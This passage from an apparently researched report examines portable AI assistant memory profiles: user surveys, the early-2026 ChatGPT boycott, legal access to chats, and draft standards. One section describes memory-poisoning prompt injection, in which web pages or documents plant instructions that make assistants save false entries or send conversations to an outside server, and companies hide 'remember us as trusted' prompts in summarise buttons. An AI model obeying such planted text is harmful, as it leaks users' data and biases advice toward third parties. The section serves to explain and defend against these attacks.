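Portability also makes it easier to leave an assistant. If Marta's assistant begins to favour its advertisers, she can take her profile to one that charges a subscription instead. Being able to leave works best against influence she can notice. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant mentioned basic income at most once in a relevant conversation, and software removed closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced. A company that took the same care could steer its customers without giving them an obvious reason to leave.

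Leaving is an even weaker remedy for sycophancy. Jain and colleagues note that people tend to prefer answers that affirm them, so some users may take their profiles to whichever assistant flatters them most. A profile can also carry the old assistant's influence along. If months of one-sided advice have led Marta to say that she trusts a particular lender, the profile will present this as her own preference. (Outsiders can plant such entries too, which a later section covers.)

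Switching assistants gives Marta a chance to check what her profile does. Before importing it, she can ask the new assistant whether she should retrain as a teacher, giving only the facts she considers relevant. After the import, she can ask again in a new chat. She should ask several times both before and after, because answers vary by chance. If the assistant becomes more cautious once it has "Prefers financial caution", she can delete that entry and see whether the advice changes back.

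## Surveys and interviews: what users know, want and do

Marta can test how "Prefers financial caution" affects the answers she gets only if she knows her assistant stored it. Most people in recent studies had some idea that assistants remember things, but few could explain how. Very few people have exported their chats, so it is hard to learn from surveys how much people want portable profiles.

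### What people think memory is

In an undated student poster, *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues note that ChatGPT turns memory on by default. Many people therefore get a profile without deciding to have one.

In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 developers built a personal website with ChatGPT and then discussed it with researchers. Fifteen knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. The general public probably knows less about this than developers do.

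Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked 18 people in China, mostly students, how they thought LLM memory worked (*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, 2025). Some believed it lasted for a single conversation. Others thought the company trained the model on their chats. A few had roughly the right idea, that the system picks out or summarises certain points and stores them separately. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

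These beliefs matter for portability. A user who thinks memory ends with the conversation has no reason to look for a profile before switching assistants, and one who thinks her chats have been absorbed into the model may assume there is nothing to take.

A larger survey could have shown how common each belief is. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users "Did you know that ChatGPT had this memory feature?" and asked 400 Gemini users a similar question. Their paper, which is about how personalisation affects test results, doesn't report the answers. The answers might have overstated how many people knew about the feature, since the ChatGPT users had just opened their memory settings on the researchers' instructions.

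### Seeing one's own entries

In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it remembered about them. They thought its memory was more detailed and less forgetful than a person's, and they wanted to see and control it more easily.

The developers in *Biased or Personalized?* were calmer. Fourteen of them looked through their saved memories and generally found them accurate, though some entries were outdated or came from one-off conversations. One was alarmed to find a date of birth and planned to delete it. Another didn't mind what ChatGPT collected as long as it personalised its answers. Some wanted it to remember their projects but not their personal lives.

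An accurate entry can still be unwelcome. Ghimire and colleagues assessed 297 entries from 55 accounts, most of which belonged to college students. Only 11% had low accuracy, but 20% did poorly on privacy and 18% were irrelevant. Just 38% were satisfactory in all three respects, so a user who imported only such entries would leave most of her profile behind.

People who use AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, often want more memory. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), companion users described telling their chatbot more as they felt closer to it, and one was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed more like a "very intelligent box". Companion users interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) were frustrated when a companion ignored what they had told it, but they also objected when it returned to something they considered settled. One had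 deliberately started a new conversation to keep a personal issue out of a new task. Some people may change assistants for the same reason, and a full import would carry over what they wanted to leave behind.

### What people want an assistant to forget

*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 US adults who had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the information into 15 categories, some familiar from privacy law, such as health and finances, and others not, such as a negative self-image or tensions with friends and colleagues. They also found that a subject can be harmless or sensitive depending on the detail. A user may be happy for an assistant to remember that she works in tech, but not that she is looking for another job while still employed.

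Marta's fear of failing at a career change, her attitude to money and her sister's diabetes each fit one of the 15 categories, while her formatting instruction fits none. "Vegetarian" might fit if her reason is religious or medical. So the entries that are hardest to justify moving are also the kind some users want gone. The study can't show how common this wish is, because the researchers recruited only people who had felt it.

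Telling these people to share less would not have helped much. Many needed advice about a relationship, their mental health or a legal problem, and couldn't get it without giving details. Others had typed while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. Afterwards, some doubted whether anything they deleted was "truly gone". One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had the same doubt about deleting memories.

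The researchers also built a prototype that lets users choose whole categories to keep out of memory. Fifteen people tried it and found it easier to understand and trust than deleting entries afterwards. They used it for about an hour with invented scenarios, so they may have missed problems that would appear in daily use. Still, their reaction supports letting people choose which categories to include when they transfer a profile.

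The interviewees in China also wanted to know what the system had inferred about them. One wanted to see the system's confidence in each inference, and another wanted to be able to delete inferences. This is some of the most direct evidence that users would value reviewing inferences before a transfer, though it comes from a small group of highly educated young people.

### Getting data out

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used an AI assistant at least monthly. Recruitment didn't mention privacy, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Forty-seven percent knew before the survey that they could export their chats. The published averages imply that only about one in ten had ever exported or backed them up.

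This is weak evidence about demand for portability. The survey came out before the import tools of March 2026, and at the time users had almost nowhere to import an exported chat history. A backup is also useful to people who don't plan to switch assistants.

Borem's *Designing a Data Subject Access Rights Tool* summarises several studies of people who asked older services for their data. In one from 2024, people examined and annotated their own exports. They wanted to know what a company had stored, how it stored and used the data, and what the data showed as a whole. But exports often consist of raw files that give times as a count of milliseconds, with any explanation in a separate document. Still, one participant was delighted to find a childhood friend whom they had once listed on Facebook as a brother.

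Borem recommends putting explanations next to the data and letting people search, correct and delete it in the same place. Chats are easier to read than a log of songs because they are mostly ordinary sentences. But few users would find the older memory entries in ChatGPT's conversation files.

Users with a readable file still need a service that will accept it. In their talk *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (June 2026), Borem and Dusseault named three kinds of barrier: exports that are hard to use, services that can't work with each other's data, and a lack of trust between companies. They said this lack of trust is part of the reason there are so few effective ways to transfer data. A company that sends a user's chats to a careless recipient may be blamed if the recipient mishandles them. Dusseault is chief technology officer of the Data Transfer Initiative, which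 is piloting a registry that vets recipients, so she has an interest in presenting trust as a problem that the industry can solve together.

### Concern and behaviour

People say they care about privacy but still tell chatbots intimate things. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health.

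Part of this gap, which researchers call the *privacy paradox*, is not contradictory, because someone can consider her health sensitive and still want an answer about it. Malki and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who feel they have no real control stop trying to protect themselves. In their survey, three quarters of those who knew they could opt out of model training had not done so. However, 74% of all participants were at most slightly concerned about training, so many of those who hadn't opted out may not have minded.

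Tran and colleagues also asked people how far they agreed that they would be willing to give chatbots access to different kinds of data in return for more personalised answers. On a scale where 50 is neutral, the average was 63 for chat history, 35 for search history, 21 for the user's device and 17 for email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month instead made little difference. Chat history, the only kind of data people were willing on average to share, is also the kind that import tools move. But the question didn't specify whether the chats would go to a different company.

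Another part of the survey did vary the recipient. Each participant rated the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The average score was 38 out of 100. Scores were about 4 points lower when the user was not told about the collection than when they were asked for consent in advance. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a university researcher or a big tech company made no detectable difference. This last result fits poorly with contextual integrity, which treats the recipient as central, but each scenario varied seven details at once, and participants may have stopped reading closely. None of the scenarios involved a transfer that the user had requested, so the low scores do not measure attitudes to portability.

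How much people share may depend on what they get in return. In March 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative reported that people were freely giving OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for them, access to their local files and account credentials. Early adopters of such a tool are not typical users. Still, an agent that carries out tasks is much more attractive than "more personalized responses", so a survey that mentions only personalization may underestimate how much people will share.

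Attitudes can also change once people see their data. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a panel that helped them remove private details from their messages, and seven said that taking part had made them think more about privacy and become more cautious. If Marta sees her whole profile before a transfer, she may want to move less of it than she would have said in a survey.

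### Several assistants at once

Many people use more than one assistant. All but one of the participants in the UK survey were using ChatGPT or had used it before, but 31% also used Microsoft Copilot and 23% used Gemini. Of the 18 people interviewed in China, 12 listed experience with more than one assistant. Such users may have several incomplete profiles, and they need a way to keep them consistent. They don't show up in figures on switching, because they can move most of their questions to a new assistant without closing an account.

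### The departures from ChatGPT in early 2026

The largest known wave of departures followed a dispute over military use of AI and had nothing to do with memory or the quality of answers. On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, for which the Defense Department had accepted similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). A boycott campaign called QuitGPT, which had started earlier in the year, then grew quickly.

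Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use, estimated what happened next, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on app reviews. The campaign's own numbers appear in Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (2026).

| Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, on 28 February | Estimate by Sensor Tower |
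| Daily US uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged 200% more than in the previous 30 days | Estimate by Sensor Tower |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on 28 February | News report in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 700,000 users pledged to cancel their subscriptions | Campaign's claim, reported by Tom's Guide |
| The campaign had 2.5 million signatures | Campaign's claim, reported by The Algorithmic Bridge |
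| Claude's free active users rose by more than 60% from the start of the year, and paid subscriptions more than doubled | Anthropic's claim |
| ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users | OpenAI's claim |

The percentages sound dramatic partly because they leave out the totals. An increase of 295% means that almost four times as many people removed the app as on the day before, but that can still be a small number if few people removed it the day before. Even if all 2.5 million signatures came from different weekly users who then left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its users.

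A shift of that size mattered much more for Claude, whose share of the mobile assistant market was under 0.5% in December 2025, compared with about 12.5% for Gemini, according to Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026). By Monday 2 March, Claude was the most downloaded phone app in the United States. Downloads exaggerate lasting change, since people can install an app in protest and never open it. Polls measure use better. Epoch AI estimated Claude's share at 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% in three successive waves, but such polls count people who use Claude alongside ChatGPT together with those whoEntirely switched from ChatGPT to Claude.

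The episode shows that some people will leave an assistant within days over its maker's conduct, which counts against the strongest claims about lock-in. It doesn't show how much they gave up, and those who left most readily may have had the least to lose. News reports such as FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) repeated advice to download one's ChatGPT history before leaving, but none of the figures shows how many people did so or used an import tool.

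It is harder to tell why the much larger number of users stayed. Some were content with ChatGPT or had no objection to the contract, and others may have wanted to leave but not to start again. Asking them wouldn't fully answer the question, because someone who has never tried to move a profile can only guess how much losing it would bother them. Comparing departures before and after the import tools appeared doesn't help either, because Anthropic released its tool within the same few days as the boycott.

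Uninstalling the app from a phone does not delete the account, so OpenAI may still hold the profiles of many people who think they have left.

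## Cases and access rights: who may read, edit or audit a profile

OpenAI stores the entry "Afraid of failing at a career change" in Marta's profile, and other people may be able to read it. Company staff look at some chats, and courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of them. Outsiders have also planted false entries in assistants' memories. If Marta transfers her profile, a second company holds a copy, and most of these risks apply there too.

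The table gives each party's position. To audit here means to check how a provider builds and uses profiles in general.

| Party | Read? | Edit? | Audit? | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user | Yes, with gaps | Yes, but inferences are difficult | No | Privacy law and the provider's settings |
| The provider's staff | Some chats | They can close an account | Internally | The provider's terms and policies |
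| A receiving provider | Whatever the user sends | Its own copy | No | The user's request |
| Parents | Seldom for teenagers | They can switch memory off in ChatGPT | No | Parental controls and children's privacy law |
| Employers | Often, on work accounts | They control how long chats are kept | Work accounts only | Their contract with the provider |
| Courts and police | Yes, with an order or warrant | No, but courts can forbid deletion | No | Procedural and criminal law |
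| Heirs | Depends on the country | Unclear | No | Inheritance law |
| Auditors and researchers | Seldom | No | ChatGPT's search from January 2027, the rest disputed | Digital Services Act |

Much of the evidence consists of individual cases, which show that something can happen but not how often it does.

### The user

Marta's right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR covers inferences such as "Prefers financial caution", which her right to move data does not cover. The EDPB's guidelines on access give the results of personalisation as an example of data that people can request. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to get their older memory entries, but it is unclear whether OpenAI now also sends what ChatGPT's background process writes.

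Businesses must disclose such inferences in California too. According to the attorney general's 2022 opinion on the state's privacy law, they may keep their algorithms secret but can't withhold an inference merely by calling it a trade secret. The opinion predates ChatGPT, but King, Klyman and colleagues concluded in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that an assistant's inferences about a particular person may fall under the same law. They analysed the privacy policies of six US developers as of May 2025.

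Marta can't tell from a list of entries when an assistant used them. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that a chatbot generates text the user never sees, that the software inserts stored facts about the user into this text, and that the developer may keep logs of both. These logs could show whether "Prefers financial caution" influenced the advice about Marta's pension. He warns that a law covering only "inputs" and "outputs" might not cover them. The GDPR's definition of personal data is broad enough to include them if the provider can link them to Marta.

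Correcting an entry is harder than seeing it. Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data, but a provider could reply that "Prefers financial caution" accurately records what its system concluded. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam. It held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that he couldn't use the right of correction to change his wrong answers, because accuracy depends on what the data is for. Marta has a better case for correction than he did, because her profile is supposed to describe her as she is now, while his exam script recorded what he knew that day.

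She could also avoid the argument about accuracy by adding "saving for course fees until 2027" to her profile, since Article 16 lets people complete incomplete data with a statement of their own.

Californians can require a business to correct any inaccurate personal information it maintains about them, but to delete only what it collected from them. Read literally, the law would let Marta correct the inference but not demand its deletion. The assistants' own settings go further and let users delete any entry they can see, though the chats it was drawn from remain.

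Text entries are technically easy to change, but a profile stored as adjusted model weights could be hard to correct. A similar problem arose in April 2024, when the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The error came from the model itself, not from a saved profile, and according to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the information but not correct it. Zweifel-Keegan has similar doubts about embeddings, because personal information can end up deep in a system where it is hard to delete.

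### The provider's staff

King and colleagues found that Google's and OpenAI's policies both allowed human reviewers to read chats for model training, and that both companies advised users not to enter personal information they wouldn't want others to see. Removing the account name doesn't always hide who is speaking. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received.

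A later study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, reported in Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study*, found that most of the providers allow human access to conversations. It proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, which would keep chats out of training, advertising and wider internal access. These studies cover chats, and it is less clear when staff may open the profile itself. But a reviewer who reads an answer that mentions Marta's course fees still learns part of her profile.

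Staff also read chats to investigate dangerous users. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a teenager who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Kulkarni (2026), in *OpenAI had banned account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*, reports that the company found the account through automated tools and human investigators but decided its activity didn't meet the threshold for telling the police. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that several employees had urged managers to alert the police.

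The case supports both sides of the argument about staff access. Investigators read private conversations without the user asking them to, and many people would now say they should have done more about what they read. The case also shows a limit of letting users control transfers. A provider's judgement that a user is dangerous is an inference about her, and she can leave it out of what she pastes into the next assistant. Sending such warnings automatically would prevent this, but it would also pass one company's mistake about an innocent person to every assistant that person uses.

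### The receiving provider

The new provider can read whatever Marta sends. It is then responsible for its own copy under the GDPR, and its own rules apply. Retention rules, for example, differ a good deal between providers. In the policies that King and colleagues analysed, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but kept those seen by human reviewers for three years, disconnected from the user's account. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

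Suppose Marta, who lives outside Europe, imports her ChatGPT archive into Gemini. A week later she notices the chat about her sister's diabetes and deletes that chat. If Google treats imported chats like others and a reviewer has already received this one, Google could keep a copy for up to three years. Google would have disconnected that copy from her account, so Marta might have no way to request it.

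Corrections don't follow a copy automatically either. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects or erases data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. When Marta pastes a summary into Claude, she discloses it herself, so OpenAI has no recipient to inform and she has to correct both copies. If OpenAI had transferred the data directly, Article 19 would arguably require it to pass on the correction. This is an advantage of direct transfer, but it would help only if the new provider could match the correction to the right entry.

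### Parents, employers and heirs

**Parents.** In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets parents of children under 13 review what a company has collected from the child and have it deleted, but it gives no such right to parents of teenagers. Google opened Gemini to children under 13 in May 2025, and OpenAI and Meta accept teenagers from 13, according to King and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't accept users under 18.

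OpenAI introduced parental controls for teenagers in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can switch off ChatGPT's memory, which prevents it from building a profile, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI may alert the parent if its reviewers see signs of serious danger. Keeping the conversations private protects a teenager who asks about something she can't discuss at home, though she may lose a feature she finds useful if her parent switches off memory.

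Parents can read chats on a child's phone. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They are suing OpenAI. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by their law firm, Edelson, says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages.

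**Employers.** An employer's power over a profile depends mainly on who holds the account. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, the organisation's administrators decide how long to keep chats, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). OpenAI also offers Enterprise customers a tool for retrieving employees' conversations. If Marta used the bank's account to ask about becoming a teacher, the bank could find out before she had decided anything. When she left, she would also need the bank's help to take those chats with her.

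European law limits how employers use this power. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an engineer's messages to his fiancée and his brother on a work messaging account, then dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go. The same reasoning seems to apply to an assistant at work, so a bank that wants to read its staff's profiles should at least tell them first.

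**Heirs.** The GDPR doesn't protect the data of the dead, so heirs' access depends on national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that parents had inherited their dead daughter's contract with Facebook and could therefore read her messages. An assistant account also rests on a contract, so German heirs could probably read a profile too. In most US states, executors can see the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had agreed. It is unsettled whether a conversation with an assistant counts as a communication under these states' laws.

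The law firm Edelson tells families that they can get access to a relative's chat logs, though it has a reason to encourage them because it is looking for clients. One of its own cases suggests that getting access can be difficult. The firm represents the estate of a Connecticut woman. Her son, who had been talking to ChatGPT for months, allegedly killed her and then took his own life. Ars Technica reported in December 2025 that the estate accused OpenAI of withholding the son's chats from the days before the deaths. The woman's heirs are asking for another person's records, which is harder to justify than asking for her own. A profile creates this conflict even in ordinary families. If Marta died, her sister might inherit an account that contained Marta's fears about her career and remarks about the sister.

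### The New York Times orders

The best-documented case of outsiders gaining access to chats is a copyright lawsuit, in which the New York Times is suing OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles. In May 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The order covered free and most paid accounts, including chats users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

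OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to listed website domains. According to OpenAI, only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored data. So if Marta lived in Ohio and in July 2025 had deleted a chat about her fear of failing, a copy could have remained in storage for months or years afterwards.

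The newspapers then asked to see chats. OpenAI had drawn a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but the magistrate judge refused. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He found that the magistrate judge had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output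 logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Anonymising the 20 million conversations reduces the risk to users, but a chat can identify someone without naming them. A colleague might recognise Marta from one that mentions her job, age, plan to teach and her sister's illness. However, the newspapers wanted evidence about their articles and had no interest in individual users.

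The orders covered chat logs, not profiles specifically. But a court that can order a company to keep deleted chats could presumably do the same for deleted memory entries. None of Marta's privacy settings would prevent this, because OpenAI's promise to erase data has an exception for legal obligations. After a transfer, a lawsuit against either company could stop that company from deleting her data.

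### Chats as evidence

More often, a case concerns the user herself. The Washington Post found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, according to Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*. That is very few compared with hundreds of millions of users, but it is a minimum, because police and litigants don't have to present in court everything they obtain. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains that in many of these cases the transcripts came from users' own devices, during a police search or the exchange of evidence in a civil case.

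People who confide in an assistant seldom expect a court to see what they wrote. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a teenage boy who asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His question later appeared in court filings, along with more intimate conversations.

Police can also seek a user's data from the provider. In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it described as the first known federal warrant for a user's data from OpenAI. Investigators were trying to identify the person behind a child abuse site and had learned of some prompts the suspect had typed into ChatGPT. US law generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge for the content of stored communications, but the user may not find out until later.

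Moving a profile by hand can leave a copy on the user's own device, where it can also be searched. If Marta saves her ChatGPT archive on her laptop to check Claude's import, anyone who lawfully searches the laptop can read two years of conversations without asking either company. A shorter summary exposes less, but it can mislead. A line such as "Prefers financial caution" looks like her own statement, and a lawyer in a dispute over money might present it as one.

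### Are chats with an assistant privileged?

In the United States, two rules can keep an opponent from obtaining legal preparations. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and her lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The *work product doctrine* protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection covered Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation. The FBI searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained that privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's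 privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to third parties, and Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. He also lacked work product protection for the last of these reasons.

Other federal courts have protected similar material. Crowell (2026), a law firm that tracks these rulings, lists two civil cases in which people without lawyers had used AI to prepare. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court described ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, and held that work product loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to. The court in *Morgan v. V2X* reached much the same conclusion but required the plaintiff to reveal which AI tool they had used. In October 2026, a Florida court took a middle position in *Fontainebleau*, holding that using an AI platform neither creates nor destroys the protection, so a party has to justify it for each document.

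The first three rulings conflict less than the law firm Mintz suggests in *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026). The courts were partly applying different tests, because attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, while work product protection can survive disclosure to someone who isn't an opponent. The courts do disagree about whether that protection covers what a person prepares without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff thought it didn't, and the Florida court thought it could.

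Most profiles would get no protection under any of these rulings, because people don't tell an assistant about their diet or savings in order to prepare a lawsuit. A transfer matters most to someone who has discussed her lawyer's advice with an assistant. Rakoff held that even if some of what Heppner typed into Claude had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On that reasoning, importing a profile that contains a lawyer's advice discloses that advice to another company. Marta should leave such entries out, and an import tool could warn her about them.

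### Entries that outsiders plant

In *memory poisoning*, an outsider plants false or self-serving entries in an assistant's memory through content the assistant reads. The outsider puts instructions in a web page, document or link, and the assistant may follow them when the user asks it to process that content. This requires no access to the user's account.

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could make ChatGPT save false memories. One of his planted entries made ChatGPT's Mac app send a user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI closed that route in September 2024, but assistants could still save entries from untrusted content. In February 2025 Rehberger demonstrated a similar attack on Gemini, using a document that a user asked it to summarise. Google considered the risk low, partly because the user had to open a malicious document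 and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory.

These were demonstrations by a researcher, but in February 2026 Microsoft reported attempts by real businesses. Over 60 days, its security team found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts contained instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it later. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many entries assistants saved or whether anyone bought something as a result.

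Importing a profile can copy a planted entry into a new assistant. Suppose the website of Northgate, an invented lender, has added "Trusts Northgate for personal loans" to Marta's ChatGPT profile. When Marta uses Anthropic's import prompt to get her preferences from ChatGPT, the reply includes this entry among the others. She pastes the reply into Claude, which stores the entry as something she supplied. Because the record no longer shows that the entry came from a web page, any safeguard in Claude against untrusted websites would miss it. If ChatGPT later removes the entry, it remains in Claude.

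A full archive may contain the conversation in which ChatGPT read the lender's page, which would help someone trace the entry. But the new assistant might also process the planted text in that conversation and save its own version of the entry.

The GDPR requires providers to keep personal data accurate and secure, so Marta could insist that either company remove the entry, but she would have to notice it first. Reading the profile before a transfer should expose crude instructions, but she may well accept a sentence that resembles her other preferences, especially if she once looked at Northgate's website. A record of where each entry came from would help more than careful reading, since "saved from a lender's web page" is suspicious even when the preference looks ordinary.

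### Auditors and researchers

Users can check their own profiles for errors, but finding a pattern across millions of profiles takes an outsider with access to the provider's systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may give outsiders this access for ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society, including those to fundamental rights, children and mental wellbeing. It must also undergo an independent audit every year, and regulators can demand data from it, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

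Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers can also request data to study these risks or OpenAI's response to them. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers can get only what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes users' profiles.

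Dash and colleagues had to recruit volunteers and rebuild memory entries from their exports. A vetted researcher might instead ask OpenAI what share of all saved entries concern health, or how often users delete inferences. The answers would help estimate how often things go wrong, which can't be done from individual cases. An auditor would still not check whether the entry "Prefers financial caution" is true of Marta, and a researcher would need a strong reason to see that entry.

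All this assumes that the designation covers memory. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues from Politico's reporting that the designation covers retrieval but not most conversation. If a user asks which candidates are standing in a local election, the DSA should apply, but it may not if she then discusses whom to vote for. OpenAI's published EU user figures also count only search use, as its spokesperson confirmed in a report cited by PYMNTS. Before the designation, an expert named Barata argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

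The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and said it would have powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as such a system, but they expect this to become clear only as the Commission begins its supervision.

Memory can affect search whatever the status of chat. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by King and colleagues, ChatGPT can use memories to inform its search queries. If Marta asks for restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegetarian ones, her profile has helped determine the results. So even on the narrow reading, an auditor assessing ChatGPT's search should be able to examine how memory affects it. The same argument doesn't cover career advice that ChatGPT gives Marta without searching the web.

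No regulator is publicly known to have opened an inquiry mainly about assistant memory. The US Federal Trade Commission came fairly close in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked, among other things, how they use or share personal information from conversations. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so the answers need not lead to a case against anyone.

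ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA's strictest rules, and Claude isn't covered by them. From January, a European who moves her profile from ChatGPT to Claude will therefore move it from a service that must have yearly outside audits to one that doesn't have to.

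## Prototypes and draft standards for portable profiles

When Marta pastes her ChatGPT profile into Claude, the text no longer shows which entries ChatGPT inferred, and anything she later deletes from ChatGPT stays in Claude. Engineers have proposed file formats, shared stores and selection tools that would solve parts of this problem. The evidence so far suggests that a design should keep stated data separate from inferences, reveal only what a task needs, apply deletions to every copy, and give providers a reason to adopt it. Some proposals meet one or two of the first three requirements well in theory. The last is the hardest to meet, and none of the big AI companies appears to support any of the new profile formats.

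### Three earlier attempts

In the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, built user models that people could inspect and correct, which she called *scrutable*. Her um toolkit, which she used to model how well people knew a text editor, stored pieces of evidence about a user, each with its source, rather than a bare conclusion. A small program worked out a conclusion whenever an application needed one. A user who disagreed could look at the evidence and add a statement of her own. In such a model, Marta would find three questions about savings accounts from one spring and her remark about course fees. "Prefers financial caution" would be only one possible reading of them.

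Kay's systems stayed mostly in universities. A designer had to define by hand what each model could contain, which is practical for modelling how someone uses a text editor but not for modelling their whole life. Companies with commercial websites probably also saw little to gain from letting customers dispute their profiles.

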